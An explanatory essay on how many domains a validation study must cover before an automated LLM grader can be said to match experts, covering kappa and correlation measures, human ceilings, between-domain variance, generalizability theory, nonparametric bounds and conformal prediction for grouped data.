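# How many domains must a validation study cover to show that an automated grader matches experts?

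## What a grader validation study measures and what it is used to claim

An automated grader is a computer program that scores or labels work in place of a person. Most are now large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. They take a piece of work and scoring instructions and return a mark or a verdict, and researchers often call them "LLM judges". Examiners use automated graders on essays and spoken tests, and AI developers use them on the output of other AI systems because there is far too much of it for people to read. The practice has spread fast in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a literature survey, counted 7 studies that used a language model as a judge in 2024, 81 in 2025, and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

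Before a grader replaces experts, its builders usually run a validation study. Experts and the grader score the same sample of work, and the builders compute how closely the two sets of scores match. Each piece of work in the sample is an item. A domain is a group of items that share a subject, a task type or a target behaviour. One would expect the grader to do about equally well across the items in a domain. A study covers a handful of domains, sometimes only one, and people then apply its conclusion to many more. Whether this is justified depends on what the study measured and what they want to claim.

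### How the comparison works

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a fairly careful example. Its benchmark asks language models to propose formulas for 118 problems from six scientific disciplines. Other language models judge the results on three scores, including whether a formula is scientifically valid and how much of a hidden equation it recovers, on a five-level scale. To check the judges, the researchers drew 135 items for each score, with equal numbers from each of nine models, spread across the judge's score levels. Five people with scientific training labelled every item without seeing the judge's label or which model wrote the formula. Their majority vote became the expert reference that the grader has to match.

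*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) distinguishes studies in which experts prepare reference answers, studies in which they score the same outputs as the grader, and studies in which they only review a sample of the grader's decisions afterwards. The last kind gives the experts' opinion of the grader but does not measure item-by-item agreement, and the two can differ a good deal. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts rated 96% of the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable, but when experts scored the answers independently, their scores were within ten percentage points of the grader's only 40% of the time.

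### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which grader and expert give the same label. It is easy to understand, but chance can inflate it when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose an expert and a grader each pass 90 of 100 essays and fail 10, and they give the same verdict on 88. If both had assigned passes and fails at random in those proportions, they would still have matched on 82 on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

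Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

In the essay example, κ is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Had both raters passed half the essays, the same 88 matches would have given 0.76. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the judge labelled all 105 responses in one sample as faithful descriptions and the authors found three of them inaccurate. Agreement was 97%, but κ was zero, which reflects the judge's failure to catch any of the inaccurate descriptions.

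Weighted kappa measures agreement on ordered scales and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Under the common quadratic weights, a miss by two levels counts four times as much as a miss by one. For the five-level equation score, Huang and colleagues found exact agreement on only 66.7% of items but a weighted kappa of 0.84, because nearly all the disagreements were one level apart.

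A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's version uses the scores themselves and Spearman's uses their ranks. If an expert gives four essays 50, 60, 70 and 80 and the grader gives them 60, 70, 80 and 90, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the grader scores every essay ten points too high. In the business benchmark, the correlation between human and automated scores was 0.54, but that figure doesn't show that the grader was 6.4 points more lenient on average. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for palliative-care patients, calls correlation coefficients inadequate for this reason. It found that 18 of 29 studies with continuous scores relied on these coefficients.

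The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. It has a consistency version, which ignores a constant offset between raters, and an absolute-agreement version, which counts the offset as error. For the four essays, the consistency version is 1 and the absolute-agreement version is about 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both because a gap between them indicates systematic bias. When there is hardly any bias, the measures have nearly the same value. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three human examiners of a Linux course had a Pearson correlation of 0.949, an intraclass correlation of 0.949 and a weighted kappa of 0.948.

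### The human ceiling

Experts also disagree with one another, so it is unreasonable to expect a grader to agree with them more than they agree among themselves. The human ceiling is the level of agreement that experts reach on the same items, and it varies widely. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks scored against objective checks such as computed values and required fields, human raters agreed with each other 99.8% of the time and with the grader 96.2% of the time, which is high but still below the ceiling. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images and reached an average weighted kappa of 0.53 with one another. The grader's kappa against each of them ranged from 0.53 to 0.58, which is unimpressive on its own but about as good as a fifth person's would have been.

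The same grader reached 0.73 against the majority vote of the four, higher than any pair of humans reached with each other. But a majority vote is a less noisy target than any one person, so the higher score doesn't show that the grader is better than a human.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculates the size of the effect. The calculation treats each rater's score as the essay's true score plus a random error. The reliability of one rater, ρ₁, is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of that rater's scores. The reliability of the average of two raters, ρ_Y, is higher because averaging halves the error variance. A grader that gave every essay its true score could reach a weighted kappa of about √ρ_Y against the average, and a grader as error-prone as one human could reach about √(ρ₁ρ_Y). In a simulation with marks from 0 to 10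 and rater errors of around two points, these ceilings were 0.90 and 0.75, while the two simulated raters had a kappa of 0.68 with each other. A grader with a kappa of 0.72 against the average in that simulation would therefore exceed the agreement between the two raters but still be less accurate than one of them.

Real raters show the same pattern. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) had 80 trained raters score recordings of 140 second-language speakers. A single rater's scores correlated at about 0.6 with the average of all 80, but at only 0.39 with another single rater's. To be fair, a grader tested against a panel should therefore be compared with a single expert tested against a panel. Huang and colleagues instead compare the kappa between their judge and the majority with the kappas between pairs of experts,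 which favours the judge. Even so, the judge's kappa on scientific validity was 0.82, at the bottom of the experts' range of 0.82 to 0.91.

### When there is no single right answer

Two experts can disagree about whether a comment is toxic and both have a point. The discussion so far leaves out such cases because it treats disagreement as noise around a true score. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that validation studies usually hide this kind of disagreement by making each rater pick one option and then combining the picks into a single label. They propose letting raters mark every option they find reasonable. In a case study with five commercial models rating toxic comments, which model looked best depended on how the researchers combined the human ratings and which agreement measure they used. The model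 chosen by the usual method did up to 34% worse than the best available one at reproducing human decisions about which comments to block.

How a study defines the expert reference can change the headline figure more than most improvements to the grader would. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of experts on 51%. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge and reported kappas of 0.84 to 0.92. Both conventions are defensible, but a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell which one was used.

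Expert disagreement also differs by domain. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts chose the better of two research reports, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. A grader that agreed with experts equally often in both fields would fall further short of the experts' agreement with each other in law.

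### Four claims of rising reach

Guerdan and colleagues define agreement as an average over a randomly drawn item. The definition leaves open where the item comes from, and the pool can be small or very large. People use validation studies to support at least four different claims:

1. The grader agreed with the experts on these items.
2. It will agree about as well on new items from these domains.
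3. It agrees about this well on average over a target population of domains, meaning all the domains to which someone intends to apply the conclusion.
4. It will agree about this well in the next single domain where someone uses it.

The first claim reports what happened and needs no statistics. The second requires the items in the study to resemble future items, and they may not. For example, Huang and colleagues deliberately included many borderline cases, so they say that their figures describe "this validation sample" and not average performance over the benchmark's raw output.

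The third claim includes domains that nobody tested, so it depends on the tested domains being representative of them. The fourth is stronger still, because individual cases can vary widely around a well-measured average. For example, knowing a town's mean July temperature to a tenth of a degree doesn't tell you how warm a particular July day will be. Someone planning to use a grader in a new subject needs the fourth claim, but usually has only a published average.

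Papers differ in how much they claim from such results. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark of appeal-court judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. The automated judge's kappa on predicted outcomes was 0.45, moderate by the usual conventions, and its correlations with the experts on other qualities ranged from 0.45 to 0.77. The paper concludes from this that automated prompts are reliable for "large-scale judicial analysis", which goes beyond the first claim to something like the third. The business benchmark paper, with a correlation of 0.54, makes what it calls a "narrower claim" that the automated scores move in the same direction as the human ones and are good enough for use in that benchmark.

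### Fixed lists and samples of domains

The third and fourth claims arise only if the tested domains are a sample from a larger set. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests graders on seven named criteria for how a chatbot should respond to a user with psychosis, such as whether it validates a delusion or fails to refer the person to help. If the graders will only ever score those seven criteria, the average over the target population is the average over the seven, and more items per criterion will make the estimate as precise as needed. An average can still hide differences between criteria. Kappa against the human consensus ranged from 0.34, for one grader on one criterion, to 1.00.

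If a company tests an essay grader on ten school subjects and sells it for use in any subject, those ten subjects are a sample, whether or not anyone drew them at random, and buyers care mostly about subjects outside it. The same domains can be a fixed list or a sample, depending on how the grader is used. The six disciplines in Huang and colleagues' benchmark are a fixed list as long as their judges score only that benchmark, but they become a sample once somebody uses one of the judges in a seventh discipline.

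Statisticians already make this choice about raters. A random-effects intraclass correlation treats the raters in a study as a sample from a wider pool, whereas a mixed-effects one treats them as the only raters of interest. In their guideline for clinical measurements, Koo and Li recommend that researchers state which model they used. A grader validation study should likewise state whether its domains represent a wider pool or are the only ones of interest.

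### A ten-domain example

Imagine a validation study with 10 domains and 50 items in each. The percent agreement between grader and experts, from the best domain to the worst, is

90, 88, 86, 85, 84, 82, 80, 78, 72 and 55.

The mean agreement is 80%. (The numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, and two of them don't correspond to a whole number of items out of 50.) An abstract would naturally say that the grader agrees with experts 80% of the time, based on 500 expert-labelled items, which sounds like a large sample.

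That sentence certainly supports the first of the four claims. The second seems reasonable for the ten domains taken together, if the items are typical of their domains, though with 50 items per domain, each domain's own figure is somewhat uncertain. For the third claim, the relevant sample size is arguably the 10 domains rather than the 500 items, which makes the margin of error around 80 wider.

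The fourth depends heavily on how one explains the 55. The experts in that domain may barely agree with each other, which would put the grader close to the human ceiling, or the domain may have contained an unusually hard mix of items. It's also possible that the grader fails at certain kinds of work. Someone about to use it in an eleventh domain would want to know how often that happens, but the study contains only one case.

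## Why the number of domains limits the conclusion more than the number of items

In the ten-domain example, fifty of the 500 items come from the domain with 55% agreement. If the study had covered a different domain instead, all fifty would have changed together, because items from one domain share whatever makes that domain easy or hard for the grader.

### Two sources of error in one average

Score each item 100 if grader and expert agree and 0 if they don't, so that averages come out in percentage points. A standard model for item j in domain i is

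agreement_ij = μ + d_i + e_ij.

Here μ is the average agreement over the target population of domains, which the third of the four claims concerns. The domain effect d_i is the difference between the true agreement in domain i and μ, and its standard deviation τ (tau) is the between-domain spread. The item noise e_ij covers everything that makes the grader and expert agree on one item but not on another in the same domain, and its standard deviation is σ.

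Now take k domains with m items in each. The study's average contains the average of k domain effects, which has variance τ²/k, and the average of km item noises, which has variance σ²/(km). If the domains are independent draws from the target population, the two add up:

variance of the mean = τ²/k + σ²/(km).

Adding domains shrinks both terms, but the number of items per domain appears only in the second. Labeling ten times as many items in the same domains therefore cuts the second term to a tenth and leaves τ²/k unchanged.

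Survey statisticians express this as a design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of the estimate compared with the same number of independent items. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²) is the share of the item-level variance that lies between domains. Because m − 1 multiplies ρ, even a small share inflates the variance substantially when each domain contributes many items.

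### The ten domains again

An analyst who treats the 500 items as independent gets a standard error of √(80 × 20 / 500), or 1.8 points, and a 95% confidence interval of 80 ± 3.5.

The alternative is to treat the ten percentages as the data. Their standard deviation, s, is 10.2 points, so the standard error is 10.2/√10, or 3.2. Ten observations estimate the standard deviation only roughly, so the multiplier comes from the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom and is 2.26 instead of 1.96. The interval is 80 ± 7.3, about twice as wide. This method doesn't require knowing τ or σ, because s² equals τ² + σ²/m on average. It also works for kappas or correlations, as long as the study computes one for each domain.

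The observed spread between domains includes item noise, which we subtract to estimate the real spread. In a domain with a true agreement of 80%, results would vary by 5.7 points from one batch of 50 items to the next. Over the ten domains, this noise accounts for about 30 of the 104 squared points in s². That leaves an estimated τ² of 74, or a τ of about 8.6 points. The share ρ is then just under 5%, but with 50 items per domain, even this small share gives a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.047 = 3.3. The 500 items therefore give an estimate of μ about as precise as 150 independent items would.

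With these values the formula gives the standard error of other designs:

| Design | Items labelled | Standard error (points) | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 domains of 50 items | 500 | 3.2 | about 150 |
| 10 domains of 500 items | 5,000 | 2.8 | about 205 |
| 20 domains of 50 items | 1,000 | 2.3 | about 300 |
| 50 domains of 10 items | 500 | 2.1 | about 350 |

Labelling ten times as many items in the same ten domains reduces the standard error from 3.2 to 2.8, and no number of extra items in those domains would reduce it below 2.7. Labelling 50 items in each of twenty domains gives a lower standard error with a fifth as many labels as that tenfold increase requires.

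In practice a new domain costs more than a new item, because someone has to find experts in it. If opening a domain costs as much as labelling c items, the best number of items per domain for a fixed budget is (σ/τ)√c. In the example σ/τ is about 4.5, so with c = 50 the best number is about 32. Fifty items per domain would be best only if opening a domain cost as much as labelling about 120 items.

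A planner can also turn the interval around and ask how many domains a given precision requires. For a half-width of h points,

k ≈ (t·s/h)².

The value of s has to come from a pilot or an earlier study. Because t depends slightly on k, the calculation takes a couple of rounds. With s = 10.2, an interval of ±5 points requires 19 domains, and an interval of ±3 points requires 47.

With few domains, the t multiplier becomes very large, reaching 4.3 for three domains and 12.7 for two. A study of one domain cannot produce a value for s, however many items are labelled, so anyone who generalizes from it is relying on a guess about τ from elsewhere.

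If the claim is only about these ten domains, the τ²/k term drops out and the margin is ±3.4 points, close to the naive result. That margin does not apply to claims about other subjects.

### What to expect in an eleventh domain

Someone about to use the grader in a new subject needs a prediction interval, a range expected to contain the true agreement in that one domain. It has to allow for the uncertainty in the average and for the distance of the new domain from it:

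80 ± t·√(τ² + s²/k) = 80 ± 2.26 × √(74 + 10.4) = 80 ± 20.8.

That gives a range from about 59% to 100% for the next subject. The study narrows the average to between 73% and 87%, but we can't tell from it whether the grader will be nearly perfect in the next subject or only a little better than in the worst one so far.

Testing more domains would narrow the confidence interval for the average to almost nothing, but the prediction interval for a new domain would stay wide. If the builders tested a thousand domains and again found τ = 8.6, the prediction interval would still be about 80 ± 17. Its width reflects how much the grader's performance varies across domains, and the only ways to reduce it are to improve the grader or restrict it to more similar subjects.

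Ten domains also give a poor estimate of τ. Without the domain that scored 55, the average rises to 83, τ falls from 8.6 to about 1.5, and the prediction interval becomes 77 to 88. A study that happened to omit that domain would have made the grader look very consistent across domains. If domain effects follow a normal distribution, as is usually assumed, the ten results are compatible with a τ from about 4 to about 18. But one very low score among nine fairly similar ones is a reason to doubt that assumption. Bounds that don't assume a normal distribution avoid this problem, but they are still based on only ten domains.

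### An old argument in psychology

Psychologists have argued about this problem for more than fifty years. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticized research on language and memory for a mistake that became known as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". An experiment might have several dozen people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs to test whether the average reading times differ. The standard test treated the people as a sample from a wider population but treated the words as if there were no others. If people read the nouns faster, a significant result therefore showed that new readers would probably also read those 20 nouns faster than those 20 verbs, but the published conclusion was about nouns in general. Clark proposed tests that treat both people and words as samples.

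Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases the ordinary tests gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. They also found that Clark's tests were very conservative when the words hardly differed. For graders, the same caution has only a modest effect with ten domains. If τ were zero, an analyst who treated the ten domains as a sample would get an interval about 15% wider than necessary. With three domains, the interval would be more than twice as wide as necessary, so the objection has some force for very small studies.

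Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) replied in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that many researchers had misunderstood the problem and were applying Clark's remedy where they didn't need it. When experimenters carefully match the words in the two conditions, or rotate the same words through both, most of the variation between words cancels and the ordinary test over people is good enough. Something similar happens when two graders score the same domains. A hard subject lowers both graders' agreement with experts, so the relevant spread is that of the difference between them, which may be much smaller than τ. This helps someone choosing between graders, but not someone who wants to know how closely a single grader matches experts, because a single grader's result still contains the whole domain effect.

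Researchers outside the study of language made the same mistake. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, wrote that brain-imaging studies universally fail to model the variation between the faces, words or other stimuli they show people, so their conclusions "technically apply only to the precise stimuli used in each study". Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, made the same criticism of most of psychology. He argued that researchers routinely treat their participants as a sample, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly intend to generalize over those too. As a result, he argued, their verbal conclusions have little to do with the quantities they calculated.

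Yarkoni (2022) answered the 38 commentaries on that article in *Replies to commentaries on the generalizability crisis*. One of them, *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), objects to seeking generality by testing in more and more settings. It argues that generalization comes from theories that explain what the settings have in common, and that past observations are an especially poor guide in psychology because people behave differently once they know more.

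I think this objection is partly right about graders.

Someone might be able to explain the 55, for instance by showing that the items in that subject depend on diagrams the grader can't read. That would help users in an eleventh domain more than several further test results would, because it would tell them which subjects to avoid. But the explanation would also need testing on domains its author hadn't seen, and for most graders nobody has such an explanation.

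Braver and Braver (2022), in *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis*, argue that the pessimism is unwarranted and that researchers can extend generality step by step, with the help of meta-analysis. For graders, this would mean pooling many small validation studies. Researchers could combine three domains from one team with four from another, provided that both teams tested the same grader and reported their results by domain.

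### Generalizability theory

The most complete set of tools for this problem comes from educational testing. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan later developed it further. The theory treats a test score as one draw from all the scores a person might have received on other tasks, from other raters or on other days.

In a generalizability study, the first of two stages, every person does several tasks and several raters score each performance. An analysis of variance then separates the variation in scores by source. Some comes from differences between people, which the test is meant to measure. Some also comes from differences in task difficulty and rater strictness, and from interactions. A large person-by-task interaction means that different people do well on different tasks.

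The second stage, a decision study, uses those components to predict how reliable a different design would be. For ranking people with n_t tasks and n_r raters, the generalizability coefficient is

σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_pt/n_t + σ²_pr/n_r + σ²_ptr/(n_t·n_r)),

where p stands for persons, t for tasks and r for raters. A coefficient of 1 would mean that a new set of tasks and raters would rank everyone in the same order. The structure is the same as in the formula for domains: extra raters do nothing to the person-by-task term, which shrinks only with more tasks.

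*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) applied the theory to practical tests. Schoolchildren worked out which paper towel held the most water or which electrical parts were inside a sealed box, and marines and navy machinists did parts of their jobs. The variation due to raters was close to zero in all five data sets, although the early worry about such tests had been that raters would be inconsistent. The person-by-task interaction made up between 48% and 82% of the total variation. Reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would have required about 8 tasks in one of the science tests, 23 in the other and 35 for the marines, but only one well-trained rater.

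Defenders of the tests suggested that the tasks were too dissimilar. Shavelson and colleagues answered that even the six sealed boxes, which are about as alike as tasks can be, showed considerable interaction. Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995) reached a similar conclusion about longer mathematics tasks in *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics*, estimating that a student might have to take 9 to 17 of them, at one to three hours each.

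### Language models as essay raters

In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) ran both stages on a Chinese-language exam. Thirty American college students each wrote two stories based on pictures and two email replies. Two trained human raters and seven language models, all since superseded, scored the 120 texts from 0 to 6. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for the models.

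Their most useful comparison here is for a single rater scoring a single task. The models' coefficient on email replies is 0.65 if we treat the task as fixed, as an ordinary correlation between two raters does, but 0.29 if we treat it as a sample from all the email tasks the exam might have set. Both calculations use the same scores, but the first counts both the person variance (0.345) and the person-by-task variance (0.433) as signal, while the second counts only the person variance. The coefficient for human raters also fell, from 0.85 to 0.54.

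The published components can also be used to estimate the effect of adding models or tasks. Two models scoring two email tasks have a coefficient of 0.51. Doubling the models to four would raise it to 0.56, and doubling the tasks instead would raise it to 0.67. These figures are rough, since two tasks of each type give a very uncertain estimate of how much tasks vary. They also measure how consistently the models rank students, not how well the models agree with experts.

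A much larger study gives a different picture. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, registered the hypotheses before collecting data and then had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The essays answered eight prompts, and each model scored each essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The variance split up as follows:

| Component | Share of total variance |
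|---|---|
| Essay, within prompt | 56.7% |
| Grader (overall severity) | 16.7% |
| Grader by essay | 14.3% |
| Repeated scoring of the same essay | 7.8% |
| Prompt | 3.5% |
| Grader by prompt | 1.0% |

The last row comes closest to measuring between-domain spread. It shows how much a grader's severity, relative to the other graders, changes from one prompt to another. At 1% it looks negligible, and it is small in absolute terms, with a standard deviation of about 16 points out of 1,000.

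The formula for the variance of a mean shows how much each component adds to the uncertainty in a grader's average severity, relative to the other graders, on prompts of this kind. The prompt term is 245/8, or 31. The essay term, after averaging the three scorings, is about 4,100/977, or 4. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance therefore comes from having only eight prompts. The interaction was the smallest component in the table, but it is divided by only 8, while the essay component is divided by 977. The standard error is about 6 points, against 2 if the prompts are ignored. An error of 6 points in 1,000 is harmless for most purposes, so eight prompts were plenty for this question.

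The sample was large enough because its prompts were so alike, all from one exam with one language and one scoring guide. When Sunkavalli compared these results with four sets of English essays, the severity of individual graders shifted by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. On Brazilian essays, replacing the five-part scoring guide with a single overall mark produced shifts almost as large. Sunkavalli treats these comparisons as exploratory, and the English essays differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Still, the comparisons show why the spread τ has meaning only for a particular target population, since the spread among prompts in one exam is weak evidence of the spread among exams.

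Averaging repeated calls to the same model reduces only the 7.8% component, and Sunkavalli found that it made scores more stable but not more accurate. An update from one version of a model to the next lowered its average score by 133 points, so a meta-analysis that pools domains across versions may be pooling different graders.

### The experts are a sample too

The formula so far treats the expert reference as given. In fact a different panel of equally qualified people would have produced somewhat different labels and a different level of agreement. Write ω for the standard deviation of agreement from one possible panel to another. If a single panel labels every domain, its peculiarities enter every score in the same direction, and the variance of the mean becomes

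τ²/k + σ²/(km) + ω².

Adding domains or items doesn't reduce the last term. In the ten-domain example, an ω of 4 points would raise the standard error from 3.2 to 5.1 and keep it from ever falling below 4. The study also couldn't detect an error shared by all ten domains, because it wouldn't show up in the differences between them.

The size of ω depends on the work being graded. The two trained raters who scored Sunkavalli's English essays differed in average severity by at most 1% of the scale, and the raters in Shavelson and colleagues' data were practically interchangeable. A scoring guide and training can evidently make the panel term small. There is less reason to expect this where experts disagree about what counts as good work, as with the toxic comments that Guerdan and colleagues studied.

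Using a separate panel for each domain reduces ω² to ω²/k, because the panels' errors partly cancel. Separate panels are often unavoidable anyway, since few people can mark both contract law and organic chemistry. But they confound panel with domain, because the spread between domain scores then reflects τ² + ω², and no analysis of those scores can separate the two. The score of 55 might be low because the grader is bad at that subject, or because the study happened to recruit three experts who mark unusually.

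Test researchers faced the same problem. Cronbach, Linn, Brennan and Haertel pointed out in 1997 that students usually take each task only once, so what looks like a person-by-task interaction may partly be day-to-day variation. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999) re-examined the data from the original task-sampling research and agreed that both the task and the occasion had contributed. A 1993 report from that research had already hinted at this. When 26 students repeated two science tasks five months apart, the person-by-task interaction accounted for 32% of the variance, and the part that also depended on the occasion accounted for 59%. The distinction mattered in practice because sorting tasks into more uniform groups would not reduce day-to-day variation.

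A grader study can separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the panel by recruiting two independent panels in at least some domains. If a second panel in the worst subject also agrees with the grader 55% of the time, the subject is probably the cause. If it agrees 75% of the time, the first panel's labels need rechecking. One repeat provides little information about ω in general, so a study would need several such pairs, and each takes as much expert time as adding another domain.

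Whether this is worth paying for depends on the intended use. A company that wants to find and fix the subjects its grader handles badly has to know which low scores were caused by the panel. A university department that will compare the grader with its own examiners doesn't need to separate the effects of subject and panel. Its examiners are also one panel among many, so it needs a prediction interval that includes the variation between panels.

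## What can be guaranteed from a given number of domains, and why their choice matters

The prediction interval of 59% to 100% for an eleventh domain depends on the doubtful assumption that domain effects follow a normal distribution. Other bounds hold for any distribution and each take one line of arithmetic, but they guarantee very little with ten or fewer domains.

### When every domain passes

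Suppose a team sets a standard of 70% agreement and the grader meets it in all k domains of the study. If the grader falls short in a share q of the target population, then k randomly drawn domains will all pass with probability (1 − q)^k. The 95% bound is the value of q at which that probability drops to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

If the true share of failing domains were any larger, fewer than one study in twenty would find no failures. When one domain fails, the same calculation also includes the probability of exactly one failure.

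| Domains tested | Share that could still fail if all pass | Share that could still fail if all but one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

Doctors use a shortcut for the middle column. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons that a complication seen in none of n patients could still have a risk of up to 3/n. They give the rule for n above 30. With three domains, it would put the bound at 100%, so small studies need the exact formula.

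The last row is familiar to nuclear engineers. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) describe the industry's practice in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*. Engineers run a reactor simulation 59 times and take the most extreme result as a limit, which gives 95% confidence that the limit covers at least 95% of possible outcomes. Using the second most extreme result takes 93 runs for the same guarantee. Hallee and Metzroth recommend using the fourth most extreme result from 153 runs, because limits from 59 runs tend to be far too cautious.

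That caution means rejecting some good graders. A grader that fails in only 2% of domains has about a 30% chance of passing in all 59 domains tested. Testing 153 domains and allowing three failures gives the same guarantee and raises that grader's chance of passing to about 64%, but hardly any team could afford 153 panels of experts.

In the ten-domain example, nine domains meet the 70% standard, so the bound is that at least 61% of domains in the population do. Assuming a normal distribution would raise this bound by only about a point, because the tenth domain, at 55%, makes the estimated spread so large. If the study had missed that domain, all nine of its domains would have passed, and the bound would be 72% without the assumption and about 88% with it. The assumption therefore adds the most reassurance when the study happens to miss the bad domain.

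The team should set the standard before it sees the scores, since otherwise it can pick whichever threshold looks best. The one safe exception is using the sample's lowest score as the threshold, because that rank can be chosen before anyone knows the score. *Nonparametric Tolerance Limits*, a handbook chapter that credits the procedure to Wilks, tabulates how large a random sample must be to have a given confidence that a given share of any continuous population lies above the sample's smallest value. If the lowest score among ten randomly sampled domains is 55, one can be 95% confident that at least 74% of the population would score above 55.

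All these figures ignore measurement error within domains. They describe the share of domains in which a grader would show at least 70% agreement on a 50-item test. A grader whose true agreement in some subject is 65% would pass such a test more than a quarter of the time. Using more items per domain reduces this error.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that upper 95% bounds like these, chosen to be conservative, may backfire when someone uses them in a later prediction or decision. It recommends being "candid" instead and combining the data with what people already know. Few people would expect a grader that passed in three subjects out of three to fail in 63% of subjects, and a company that used that bound in its cost calculation might reject a good grader.

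Suppose that similar graders have failed in about one domain in ten, and an analyst expresses this as a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9. If the new grader passes in three domains, the expected share of failing domains is 8% and the upper 95% bound is 22%. These figures seem a more sensible basis for a decision, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the earlier graders. The analyst therefore needs results for graders that are similar, in comparable domains, and should show how much of the conclusion depends on them.

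### The chance that a new domain is the worst yet

A simpler argument applies to a single new domain. If the new domain and the k tested ones are all random draws from one population, each is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new one scores below all the tested ones with probability at most 1/(k + 1). With ten tested domains that limit is 1/11, or about 9%, and lowering it to 5% takes 19.

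Nineteen domains are enough here, although the table lists 59, because here the 5% is an average over possible studies rather than a guarantee about the study in hand. Across many studies of 19 random domains, an average of 5% of the domains in the population score below the study's lowest domain. In one in twenty of those studies, though, the share is about 15% or more. With 59 domains, the share is 5% or more in only one in twenty studies.

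By the same argument, a new domain's measured agreement falls between the lowest and highest of ten earlier scores (55 and 90 in the example) with probability at least 9/11, or 82%. Raising that probability to 95% requires scores from 39 domains.

### Conformal prediction for grouped data

Conformal prediction extends the rank argument to individual predictions. In the basic version, an analyst finds the value that, say, 90% of past errors stay below, with a small correction for sample size, and uses it as the limit for the next error. The guarantee holds for any distribution, but only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. Errors from grouped data aren't exchangeable, because two essays from one subject resemble each other more than two from different subjects.

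Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, treat the groups themselves as random draws from a population. Their simplest method is to pick one observation at random from each group and discard the rest. The remaining k observations are exchangeable with an observation from a new group, so the ordinary method works, but the sample size is then k, however many items each group contained. A two-sided 95% interval needs 39 groups, and with fewer the method returns the whole scale. A limit on the size of an error requires more than 19 groups. A more cautious method, which builds an interval within each group and then combines the intervals, needs 79.

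Discarding most of the data makes the result depend on which observations are picked. Dunn and colleagues therefore also tried two alternatives, repeating the draw many times and averaging the groups' distributions. Averaging the distributions gave the narrowest intervals, but in simulations these covered less than the targeted 90% of new observations when there were about 35 groups or fewer.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, found a small correction that fixes this. Each of the k groups gets a weight of 1/(k + 1), shared equally among its items. The remaining 1/(k + 1) goes to an imaginary infinite error, which represents the unseen group. In their simulations with an 80% target, when ten groups were used to set the limit, the corrected intervals covered 85.5% of new observations and simple averaging covered 76.6%. With fifty groups,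 coverage was 81.3% and 79.5%, and the corrected intervals were about 30% narrower than with ten.

Suppose a grader marks essays out of 100, and its error is the gap between its mark and the expert's. With ten subjects of 50 essays each, a 90% limit on the gap for one new essay in one new subject has to cover 495 of the 500 observed gaps. An analyst who treated the essays as independent would cover only 451. No finite limit can be guaranteed at 95%, because the imaginary error that stands in for the new subject has a weight of 9%, and a 95% guarantee can leave out only 5%.

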